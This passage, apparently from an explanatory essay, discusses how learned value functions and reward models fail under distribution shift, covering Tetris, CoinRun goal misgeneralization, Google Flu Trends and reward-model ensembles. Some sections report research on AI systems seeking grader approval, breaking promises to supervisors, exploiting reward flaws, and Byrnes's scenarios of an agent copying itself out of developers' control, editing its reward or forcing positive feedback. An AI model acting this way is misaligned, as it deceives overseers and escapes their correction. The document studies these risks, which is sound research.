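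Experience corrects such errors backward, starting with the step closest to the change. Suppose, for simplicity, that one visit is enough to learn the new average outcome of a step. On the first trip after the gate starts closing, the robot leaves the depot for a bridge whose stored value is still 9, so the depot's value stays at 8.1. At the bridge, the robot learns about the gate and lowers the bridge's value to 4.5. The depot's value falls to 4.05 only on the second trip. If there were ten stages before the gate, the correction would take about ten trips to reach the start, and longer with the usual methods, which move each estimate only part of the way to its new value on each visit.

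Reward models can also depend on the behaviour of a particular agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused learned reward models to train new policies from random initialisation, and the reward models sometimes failed. Earlier studies had mainly measured the performance of agents trained alongside their reward models, which would not reveal the problem.

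### Why rough values are enough in Tetris

A wrong value does harm only if it changes a choice, which can be rare, as in the video game Tetris. Pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a grid, and the player decides where each one lands. Full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Tetris has about 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states, far too many to store a value for each, so most programs score each possible placement with a weighted sum of features.

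The survey by Algorta and Şimşek (2017), *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, gives a formula that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-declared average player, tuned by trial and error:

score = −4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells.

Wells are narrow shafts that are open at the top. Transitions are switches between full and empty cells along a row or column, so they measure how ragged the pile is. Eroded cells give credit for completing lines. Five of the six weights are 1 or −1, yet the formula cleared an average of 660,000 lines per game. Several earlier programs that learned their weights from experience but used cruder features cleared a few thousand at most.

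*Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* examined how far a player could narrow the choice of placements without knowing the exact weights of BCTS, a stronger evaluation that adds two features to Dellacherie's six. Algorta and Şimşek report that a falling piece has a median of 17 possible placements. A player who knows only the sign of each weight can use simple dominance to reduce these to a median of 3. If the player also knows the order of the weights, cumulative dominance leaves a median of 1.

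Suppose that, under Dellacherie's formula, placement A leaves one hole fewer than placement B but lands one row higher, and they are otherwise equal. The signs of the weights aren't enough to decide between them, but a player who knows that holes matter more than height can choose A without knowing that they matter four times as much. The exact weight matters only when the height difference is larger. A is still better if it lands three rows higher than B, but worse if it lands five rows higher.

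A program can also learn the signs of its weights first and their sizes later. The program in *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019) simulated ten short continuations of every possible placement and chose the placement with the best average result. For each feature, it counted how often the chosen placement had more of it than most of the alternatives, and how often it had less. It fixed the sign once the difference between the counts was too large to be chance. Until it had all eight signs, it gave each feature with a known sign a weight of 1 or −1 and ignored the rest. After that, it gradually let the weights differ in size.

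Over 100 repetitions on a small board, this program learned faster than rivals that also had to discover the signs, and it quickly approached the performance of a version given the signs. In its equal-weights stage, the program already played well compared with the other methods early in training.

These results depend on the features and on the player. One referee of *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* worried that its main lesson was that good hand-made features make decisions easy. The study also found simple dominance in backgammon, but again with specialised features. Another referee noted that the structures were especially common in positions reached by good players, whether programs or people. An agent that reaches messier positions may therefore face more choices in which the exact weights matter.

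A change in the scoring would end the easy decisions in Tetris even if the pieces and the board stayed the same. Researchers usually award one point per cleared line. Many commercial versions give a bonus for clearing several lines at once, with the largest for clearing four by dropping the long I-shaped piece into a deep well. Algorta and Şimşek think a linear evaluation is probably not the best choice under that scoring.

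Dellacherie's formula suggests why. It subtracts 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 points for a well four cells deep, the same penalty as for two and a half holes. Under the bonus scoring, keeping such a well open can be the best plan when the rows beside it are full but is a bad one when they are not, and no fixed weight on wells can express this difference. The dominance filter makes the error worse because it can discard the placement that keeps the well open, whatever the sizes of the weights. Here a change in the reward alone causes the cue reversal described earlier.

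### Overrated actions in fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of past medical treatments. Unlike a Tetris program, it cannot test a doubtful action by trying it, so scattered errors in its value estimates become a bias towards untried actions.

To choose between actions, a system needs a value for each action in each state, usually written Q(s, a). A common version of Bellman's equation assumes that the agent will always take the best action later:

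Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × highest Q(s′, a′)],

where the highest value is over all actions a′ available in the next state.

Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to produce an overestimate. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. The equation then adds 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4, to the previous state's estimate. If every state adds new errors of the same size, the overestimate grows to 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 13.9.

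An agent that is still acting in the world corrects some of its overestimates, because it tries the overrated actions and gets less than it estimated. A system limited to fixed data can't correct its estimate for an action missing from the records. Suppose two actions that appear in thousands of records are each worth 1, while eight untried actions are each worth 0. If the estimates for the untried actions have a standard deviation of 2, there is a 95% chance that at least one exceeds 1, so the system will nearly always choose an action it has no data on. This happens even when the errors are as likely to be too low as too high, because choosing the highest estimate favors actions whose values are overestimated.

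The standard correction, pessimism, lowers an action's estimated value when there is little evidence about it. In the example, suppose the system subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, and the estimates for the two familiar actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their scores fall to about 0.8, and an untried action needs an estimate above 4.8 to beat them. The chance that at least one of the eight untried actions has such an estimate is about 6%.

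However, pessimism also makes the system reject good options. If one of the untried actions were really worth 3, three times as much as the familiar ones, its estimate would exceed 4.8 only about 18% of the time.

Neural networks don't come with a standard error for each action, so developers need a substitute. Aviral Kumar and colleagues published a widely used one, conservative Q-learning, in 2020. In its best-known form, it adds this penalty to the usual training error:

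α × [log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions],

where α sets the strength. The first term is dominated by the actions with the highest values, so training pushes those values down. The second term pushes up the values of actions that appear in the records. An untried action with a high value is therefore pushed down without any compensating push up. The effect is similar to that of the penalties discussed earlier, which keep a policy close to the base policy.

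Pessimism protects against missing evidence but not against outdated evidence. If the robot's records contain a thousand crossings from before the gate started closing, its estimate for the bridge route has a small standard error and receives hardly any penalty, so the system will rely on the estimate even though it is wrong.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

Even plentiful, current experience can produce a misleading evaluation if two features always occurred together in training. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place.

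The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, so they had kept their skills but applied them to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The reward in CoinRun was always for the coin, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly.

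The agents had an actor that chose moves and a critic, or value function, that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. Correcting only one might therefore leave the other's error in place.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this fault because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. It also describes a method that let an agent keep learning on the new levels without reward information, after which the agent would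 turn back for a coin it had missed.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not made colour a better cue than shape, so the outcome depended on which one the network happened to rely on.

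A few counterexamples in training can prevent the error. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how many are needed. Suppose the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return can produce this agent. The paper's theorem generalises this argument, but shows only that the failure is possible, not that it is likely.

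In their experiments, agents given ordinary training learned to ignore location once it was misleading in about 10% of levels in two small maze games and about 1% in a third. Even at 10%, location was a highly valid cue, right in about nine levels out of ten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained tool-using agents that still followed an irrelevant cue when it was right 80% of the time. Part of the reason may be that these agents received no penalty for needless web searches, whereas a mouse that runs to an empty corner loses reward. The number of counterexamples required seems to depend on the task and on how heavily training penalizes the mistake.

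Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that search for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods keep returning to those levels. They prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return after the shift, provided the agent can observe the level and training could have drawn on the new levels.

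The most flexible method worked at every nonzero share of informative levels tested, down to one in 100,000, when it had the true best return. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results. The agent rarely did well on the informative levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

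### Are inventive plans always unfamiliar?

In CoinRun, the researchers caused the distribution shift by moving the coin. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable planning agent would cause the shift itself. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience.

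An agent that plans ahead has to judge a plan before carrying it out, when no reward has arrived yet, so it relies on its value function. Training makes that function approximate the reward in the kinds of situation the agent has met. An inventive plan leads to situations the agent has not met, where the approximation can fail. The reward corrects the value function once the agent has carried out the plan, but for some plans this is too late. Byrnes gives the examples of a plan to copy the agent out of its developers' control and a plan to edit the agent's reward function.

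His analogy is an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to it, but many people refuse to try it because their learned values count addiction as bad. Some addicted people take medicines that block the drug's effect or make it unpleasant, which amounts to changing their own reward function. Most of us approve of these choices, but a developer who relied on reward to control an agent would worry if the agent behaved the same way.

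The most direct reply is that experience usually corrects such errors, and Byrnes accepts it in the discussion below his essay. Once an agent has tried something, it is no longer unfamiliar. He describes a woman who has always enjoyed jazz but is now depressed. She puts some on, gets no pleasure from it, turns it off and probably won't try again. By his account, the danger is limited to irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids, because in neither case is the error corrected in time. This narrows the argument considerably, though the plans he worries about most are irreversible.

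Silver has suggested that human feedback could provide the correction. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would change course as soon as its actions began to distress people. That could work for gradual harm that people notice, but it would not undo a single irreversible step. Byrnes adds that an agent could raise its reward by forcing people to give positive feedback.

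Unfamiliarity alone also doesn't make an evaluation wrong. Tetris programs almost never meet the same position twice, yet a handful of features guides them well because holes and height relate to value in the same way in new positions as in old ones. An inventive plan is dangerous to judge only if it changes how cues relate to value, as stopping a car on the ramp did in the traffic simulator. Byrnes's argument therefore needs the premise that inventive plans tend to break such relations. Search makes this more likely because picking the highest-scoring of thousands of plans favours those the value function overrates.

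An agent's learned values can also become wrong as its abilities grow. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that original scientific work requires an AI system to learn new facts and skills, and that the resulting changes in its capabilities are a source of dangerous shifts. For example, an agent that learned to assign a low value to a research problem it could not solve may undervalue that problem once it can solve it.

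More training on the reward does not fully solve the problem either. In *Reward Function Design*, published later in 2025, Byrnes argues that if developers keep fitting the value function to the reward, the agent learns to exploit the reward's mistakes, but if they stop early, it keeps whatever errors its values already contained.

Pessimism would make a planner safer by assigning lower values to unfamiliar plans, but those include the inventive plans that developers want. Byrnes similarly considers long-term plans that people cannot understand good for capability but bad for safety. He is writing about a kind of agent that does not yet exist, and he relies on reasoning and human analogies rather than experiments. The CoinRun experiments show that a value function can value the wrong feature, but their agents did not invent plans, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often a value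 function would mislead an inventive planner.

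## Do simpler rules, larger models or more varied training cope better with change?

The CoinRun agents failed when researchers moved the coin, and the delivery robot's values became outdated when a gate started closing. Developers can't foresee every such change, so they want agents whose way of evaluating options still works after an unexpected one. Gigerenzer's work suggests using a simpler rule. Developers of language models more often turn to larger models or more varied training.

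### The stable-world principle

According to the stable-world principle in *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023), complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. Chess and Go fit this description because their rules never change. For predicting human behaviour, such as whether an offender will reoffend, simple algorithms with a few cues typically do as well as complex ones and need less data.

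Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent who must choose between letting a child swim in a river or climb trees. The record so far is one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. If nothing has changed, one more accident barely alters the record and the river is still safer. But a crocodile is good reason to think the river has changed, so the parent should go by the latest event and ignore the record.

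The principle is useful only if someone can tell in advance whether a situation is stable. Otherwise, every failure of a complex model could count as proof that the world was unstable.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

The main evidence comes from forecasting flu. Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the actual share after a delay. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million queries and fitted them to data from 2003 to 2007. In a test on 2007 and 2008, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

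Google's flu model had learned that flu cases are high in winter and low in summer. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, the model underestimated the outbreak for months. Google expanded it to about 160 variables, and it then overestimated doctor visits for flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google revised the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

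Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal last week's. Between 18 March 2007 and 9 August 2015, the heuristic's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. The average error as a percentage of the true figure was 9% for the heuristic and 20% for Google.

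The CDC revises its figures as late reports come in, so this comparison gave the rule slightly better data than a forecaster would have had at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated it with the figures as first published, for the weeks that had them.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Average error (% of true figure) | Median error relative to the rule's |
|---|---|---|---|
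| Last week's figure | 0.27 | 13% | 1.00 |
| Regression on last week's figure | 0.24 | 12% | 1.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.42 | 20% | 1.62 |

The last column shows the median of each method's error divided by the rule's error in the same week. The regression, whose two parameters were updated every week, was more accurate than the rule on average but less accurate in a typical week.

### Did simplicity win, or fresh data?

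The rule received a new official figure every week, while Google revised its model only three times in eight years. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that this difference explains the result and that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confused simplicity with adaptability.

Castle's argument concerns a sudden shift in the average. As an invented example, suppose the weekly figure is a fixed mean plus independent noise with variance 1, and the mean then jumps by 3. The table gives the expected squared error of three forecasts.

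| | Always the old mean | Last week's figure | Average of the last four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Week of the jump | 10 | 11 | 10.25 |
| One week later | 10 | 2 | 6.3 |
| Two weeks later | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Four weeks later | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Nobody predicts the jump, but a forecaster who repeats last week's figure recovers after a single bad week. Repeating the figure also carries over last week's noise, which doubles the error in quiet times. Always forecasting the old mean is at least as simple, but a forecaster who does so never recovers. In this model, repeating last week's figure is better after a jump larger than one standard deviation of the noise. This gives "unstable" a measurable definition, at least for this kind of change.

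In the flu study, Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a simple rule that relies on old data, predicting each week's share from the same week a year earlier. This rule also uses just one past figure, but its average error was 0.73 percentage points, nearly twice Google's.

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a complex model that was refitted every week to the previous two years of data. The model's inputs were past flu reports and the frequencies of 100 search terms. A penalty set most of the weights to zero, so the model used 14 search terms on average. The table shows average errors as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's figure.

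| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's figure | 1 | 1 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 1.83 | 5.03 |
| Google Flu Trends plus the last three flu reports, refitted weekly | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Adding recent reports to Google's estimates made them slightly more accurate than the simple rule over the whole period. ARGO's errors were about a third smaller than the rule's. ARGO also underestimated swine flu at first, but it corrected this the following week by shifting weight from past flu levels to searches. Its designers had the advantage of already knowing how Google's model had failed.

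Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, reached a similar result with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model corrected Google's estimates using flu reports and estimates from the preceding weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, Google's worst. The simple rule therefore seems to have outperformed Google mostly because it used fresh data, and a complex model that also had fresh data did better than the simple rule.

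### The commentaries and the reply

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, object that the study covers only one time series, so it is hard to generalize from. The wider evidence is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods increased forecasting error by 27% on average, but Castle points out that a highly complex model won M4, a large forecasting competition.

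Moss, in a commentary with the same main title as Castle's, considers one week's notice too short for health services to prepare. The rule is also less accurate for predictions further ahead. Gigerenzer describes a later contest in which no complex model beat the rule at one to two weeks, but a neural network predicted best at three to four.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agree that adaptability matters and note that Castle's own analysis favours their rule after a shift. They think the real task is to find out which model suits which situation. They also tested rules that add a fraction of the latest weekly change to last week's figure. The average error stayed between 0.17 and 0.20 percentage points whatever fraction they used, from zero to one. Castle suggests that strict statistical selection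 prevents overfitting, but they reply that choosing 45 variables out of 50 million search terms did not prevent it in Google's model.

### Why a frozen reward model gets no such help

A reward model has no equivalent of the CDC's weekly report. It keeps applying what it learned from older answers unless its developers ask people to compare the system's latest ones and then retrain the model. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training as many rounds in which a system writes new answers and a reward model or language model scores them. Those scores come from another learned evaluation, not from new observations of the truth.

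The recency rule, which repeats last week's figure as its forecast, has a further limitation as a model for AI systems. Moss notes that a decision such as making face masks compulsory changes the process being forecast, so officials need separate forecasts with and without the mandate. The recency rule gives the same forecast for both. A reward model likewise has to rank answers that nobody has judged yet, which a rule that only repeats past observations can't do.

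A fairer test of simplicity would compare a simple rule and a complex one after freezing both. Gigerenzer reports one such comparison, of models predicting survival in patients with bladder, breast and ovarian cancer. When researchers fitted the models to one population and applied them to another, equal weights did as well as ridge regression and the similar lasso method, but not clearly better.

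### Networks and easy cues

Researchers wrote down and chose the simple rules in Gigerenzer's contests. A neural network can also end up with a simple rule, but for a different reason. Take-the-best orders cues by validity, while a network learns cues in an order that also depends on how easy they are to detect.

In an invented example, a linear model starts with zero weights and learns from two yes-or-no cues. The hard cue is always right. The easy cue is right 90% of the time, but its signal is three times as strong. Under gradient descent, the usual training method, a cue's influence at first grows in proportion to its correlation with the right answer times the square of its signal strength. The easy cue's influence therefore starts out growing 7.2 times as fast as the hard cue's (0.8 × 9 compared with 1 × 1).

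| Training time (arbitrary units) | Influence of easy cue | Influence of hard cue | Choice when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.17 | Easy cue |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.34 | Easy cue |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.53 | Hard cue |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.83 | Hard cue |

The model is right in 90% of cases until about time 1.6, when the hard cue takes over and accuracy jumps to 100%. The 10% of cases in which the cues conflict drive this change. If the easy cue were also right every time, its influence would settle at 0.9 and the hard cue's at 0.1, and longer training would not change them. The model would follow the easy cue whenever the two later conflicted.

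*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such an order in deep reinforcement learning, and tests it in a small grid world. Training there moved in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The theory it extends, known as singular learning theory, compares solutions by a cost that is roughly

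n × error + λ × log n,

where n is the amount of data and λ measures the complexity of a solution. In the extension, regret takes the place of error. Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complex policy has a regret of 0.02 and a λ of 50. The simple one then has the lower cost until n reaches about 4,800. If a shortcut has no regret at all in training, however, a more complex policy never becomes cheaper, whatever the value of n.

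*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a real pneumonia classifier that made this kind of mistake. It learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of disease. Simplifying such a model could leave it with only the shortcut.

### Larger models

If simple solutions can be shortcuts, a larger model might do better because it can pick up cues that are harder to detect. Ben Taieb and Taylor note that very large networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict new cases well, so size does not necessarily cause high variance. But the new cases in that research usually come from the same source as the training data, so the finding is only weak evidence about performance under distribution shift.

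Fein and colleagues included two sizes of one reward model, Skywork-Qwen, in their tests of agreement with the user. If half of the users' suggestions are correct, the test results imply the following error rates.

| Parameters | All errors | Errors in the user's favour | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.5% | 21.5% | 73% |
| 8 billion | 14% | 12% | 86% |

The larger model made about half as many errors, but a greater share went in one direction. Greater size seems to have reduced scattered errors more than systematic ones. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and each was tested on questions it had answered correctly without a suggestion, so the two sets of questions differed.

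In the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, larger reward models allowed policies to reach a higher gold reward. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Enlarging the reward model may therefore bring little net benefit if developers also enlarge the policy trained against it.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. Correctness is a hard cue to use, and working through a calculation could make it easier. This should help most with maths and code. It should help less when the training labels favour jargon or flattery, because the model can reason its way to the same preference. Both expectations are inferences from how these models work.

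### More varied training

Varied training addresses shortcuts more directly, because a cue that works in one environment may fail in the next. In CoinRun, a few training levels with randomly placed coins were enough to help. Ben Taieb and Taylor describe a similar development in forecasting, where a single model learns from many time series. Such a model can be more complex with less risk of overfitting, and several of the top entries in the M4 competition used this approach.

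Variety also affects which habits training reinforces. Suppose a system can earn reward in two ways. A local trick works in only one environment, where it initially appears in one answer out of 100. A general strategy works in every environment but initially appears in only one answer out of a million. Each training step multiplies the odds of whatever it reinforces by 1.01, and 1,000 steps are divided equally among the environments.

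| Number of environments | Growth of each local trick | Growth of the general strategy | More common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | Local trick |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | Local trick, narrowly |
| 100 | 1.1-fold | 21,000-fold | General strategy |

The numbers are invented and the model ignores competition between the two during training, but it shows why variety favours general strategies even when the total amount of training stays the same. Developers want many of these strategies, such as careful reading or checking arithmetic, but another is to work out what the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) will score highly.

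The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this last strategy, called reward-seeking, more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Current training is already very varied, with about a million environments by Lambert's estimate.

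In the terms of ecological rationality, the grader's approval is a perfect cue during training, because the reward is the grader's verdict and a correct guess about that verdict never points to the lower-rewarded answer. Adding environments can expose a shortcut such as using the coin's location, but not this one. Correcting the grader's mistakes doesn't expose it either, because the system can then learn to predict the corrected verdict. Using this cue requires a system that can model its grader, which a CoinRun agent cannot do. A large language model that has read about how developers train such models may find this much easier.

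### Measuring reward-seeking

A system that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its designers' intentions whenever the two agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore studied cases where the grader conflicts with another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first set, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python code, while the other authority prefers ordinary loops. The second set reverses these preferences. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second. If the first does so in 80% of tasks and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

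They applied this method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the gap stayed small and changed much less.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents described graders as rewarding honesty or finished tasks. This made little difference to the early version.

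Højmark and colleagues checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second such model, which had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

Reward-seeking grew during one training run, but these results don't show that variety caused it. The experiment compared earlier and later stages of the same run, so the later versions had also had more training. Separating the effect of variety from that of more training would take several runs of equal length with different numbers of environments.

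If varied training does favour reward-seeking, it would change which errors a system makes as well as how many. A system that has learned a separate trick for each environment will fail in different ways when those environments change. A reward-seeking system would favour whatever its graders overrate in all of them. Using graders with different faults would penalise a fixed habit, such as always writing long answers, but a system that can tell which grader it faces could still adapt to each one.

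## Can a system tell that its fast evaluation no longer fits?

In the theory of ecological rationality, people know several simple rules, such as take-the-best and tallying, and use each one where it works. Gigerenzer's group calls these rules the adaptive toolbox. The toolbox helps only if people notice when a rule has stopped working. An AI system that relies on a fast evaluation likewise needs to notice when that evaluation has stopped working.

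### Learning which rule to use

People could choose a rule by calculating in advance what each would cost and earn. But they would need a rule for that calculation too, and another to choose that one. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn from payoffs instead. In their theory, strategy selection learning, a person has an expectancy q for each rule, which reflects how well the rule has paid so far. The probability of using rule i is its share of the total:

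p(i) = q(i) / (sum of the expectancies of all rules).

After each choice, the person updates the rule they used and leaves the others unchanged:

new q(i) = old q(i) + payoff.

A person's starting expectancies depend on their initial preferences and how firmly they hold them. In an example from *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008), a person starts with 15 units of expectancy for one rule and 3 for another. The second rule has to succeed at least 12 times before the person likes both equally.

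Rieskamp tested the theory on a 2003 experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues. Participants earned 7 pence for picking the better of two shares and paid 1 penny for each cue they looked up. Buying all six cues left them with at most 1 penny, while guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Anyone who had worked this out would have used few cues from the start. But Rieskamp estimated that 14 of the 24 participants initially preferred to weigh all the cues, and take-the-best became the more common rule only with practice.

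The theory predicts slow recovery when the environment changes. Suppose take-the-best has an expectancy of 70 and a weighted sum of cues has 20. After a change, take-the-best earns an average of 0.6 per use and the weighted sum earns 0.8. At first, the person still uses take-the-best 78% of the time, so its expectancy grows by about 0.47 per choice, compared with 0.18 for the better rule. The better rule needs about 8,600 choices to catch up. If the person forgot 7% of every expectancy at each choice, catching up would take about 90 choices. Recovery is also faster if the old rule starts to lose money, because losses lower its expectancy directly.

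### People who kept an outdated rule

Bröder and Schiffer studied such a change in 2006 with 120 participants, who repeatedly chose the most profitable of three shares. Four cues described each share, and each cue value a participant looked up reduced the gain by 4%. Take-the-best earned more than a weighted sum in one environment and less in the other. After 80 choices, the environment changed for half of the participants, and half of those received a hint about the change. Everyone then made another 80 choices.

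Rieskamp later reanalysed the data. The table shows the share of participants whose choices best matched the rule that paid more.

| | Take-the-best pays more | Weighted sum pays more |
|---|---|---|
| First 80 choices | 79% | 58% |
| Last 80 choices, same environment as before | 77% | 70% |
| Last 80 choices, after a change to this environment | 65% | 27% |

Most people who had practised take-the-best kept using it after it stopped being the better rule, although they saw the payoffs after every choice. People who faced the opposite change seem to have adapted better, but this depends on the analysis. When Bröder and Schiffer allowed for more kinds of weighted sum, they found no switch to take-the-best. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, describe weighing many cues as the slightly more persistent habit.

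People adapt much better to a new task than to a change in a familiar one. Across 11 conditions with new tasks, Bröder and Newell found a correlation of 0.83 between the payoff from take-the-best and the number of people who used it. After a change, neither a hint nor a switch to a similar but different task helped much. They suggest that people select rules differently once they have a routine. Rieskamp argues that a single learning process explains both results, since people who strongly prefer one rule seldom try the other and so seldom discover that it now has a higher payoff. But the original theory predicted even slower adaptation than Rieskamp observed. Adding forgetting made the predicted switch faster, though the simpler version still fit 90 of the 120 participants better once Rieskamp penalised the extra complexity.

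*Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017) offers a rival theory in which people learn to predict how well each rule will perform on a given problem. Someone who did this could switch rules as soon as they recognised the kind of problem, if they had met that kind before.

*Has the World Changed?* points out that routines protect people from overreacting in volatile environments, and that it is often hard to tell whether an environment has changed. A person who switches rules after every bad result will abandon good ones because of bad luck.

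### When AI systems have the necessary feedback

A system needs an alternative rule, and feedback on true value after the change, to switch for the right reason. The delivery robot gets this feedback because it misses deliveries when a gate is closed. A coding system gets some if its programs must pass tests, and a maths system does if someone knows the right answers. Poor tests give poor feedback, and no feedback will correct the system if its developers have stopped updating it.

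A chatbot that gives advice usually has no such feedback during training. Its payoff is the reward model's score, so learning from payoffs would strengthen any way of answering that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore need other signs that the evaluation no longer fits. The table shows which of the seven changes of environment each sign should reveal, as inferred from how the methods work.

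| Change | Disagreement among reward models | Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Fresh human labels | Reasoning before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar cases | Rarely | Yes, over many cases | Yes | No |
| Cues come apart | If the models use different cues | If it registers the combination | Yes | Often |
| A cue's relation to value reverses | Rarely | Not if inputs look the same | Yes | If the context explains why |
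| Trade-offs replace dominance | Often | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Something valuable begins to vary | Often | Usually | Yes | Often |
| The system selects for the score | Only errors the models don't share | Usually | Yes, on current outputs | Partly |
| Consequences of actions change | No | No | Once outcomes are known | If it has the new facts |

### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can train several reward models, average their scores, and treat disagreement as a warning. Some also subtract the standard deviation of the scores from the average, so that disputed answers rank lower. But disagreement between models trained on the same data mostly reflects variance between training runs, not bias that all the models share. For example, if five models judge answers only by their detail, they will all overrate detailed answers and may not disagree enough to trigger a warning.

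Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how the error divides. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

error variance of the average score = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average, once the models are on a common scale. The two quantities add up to σ². For five models with σ² = 1, they are as follows.

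| Correlation of errors | Error left after averaging | Visible as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
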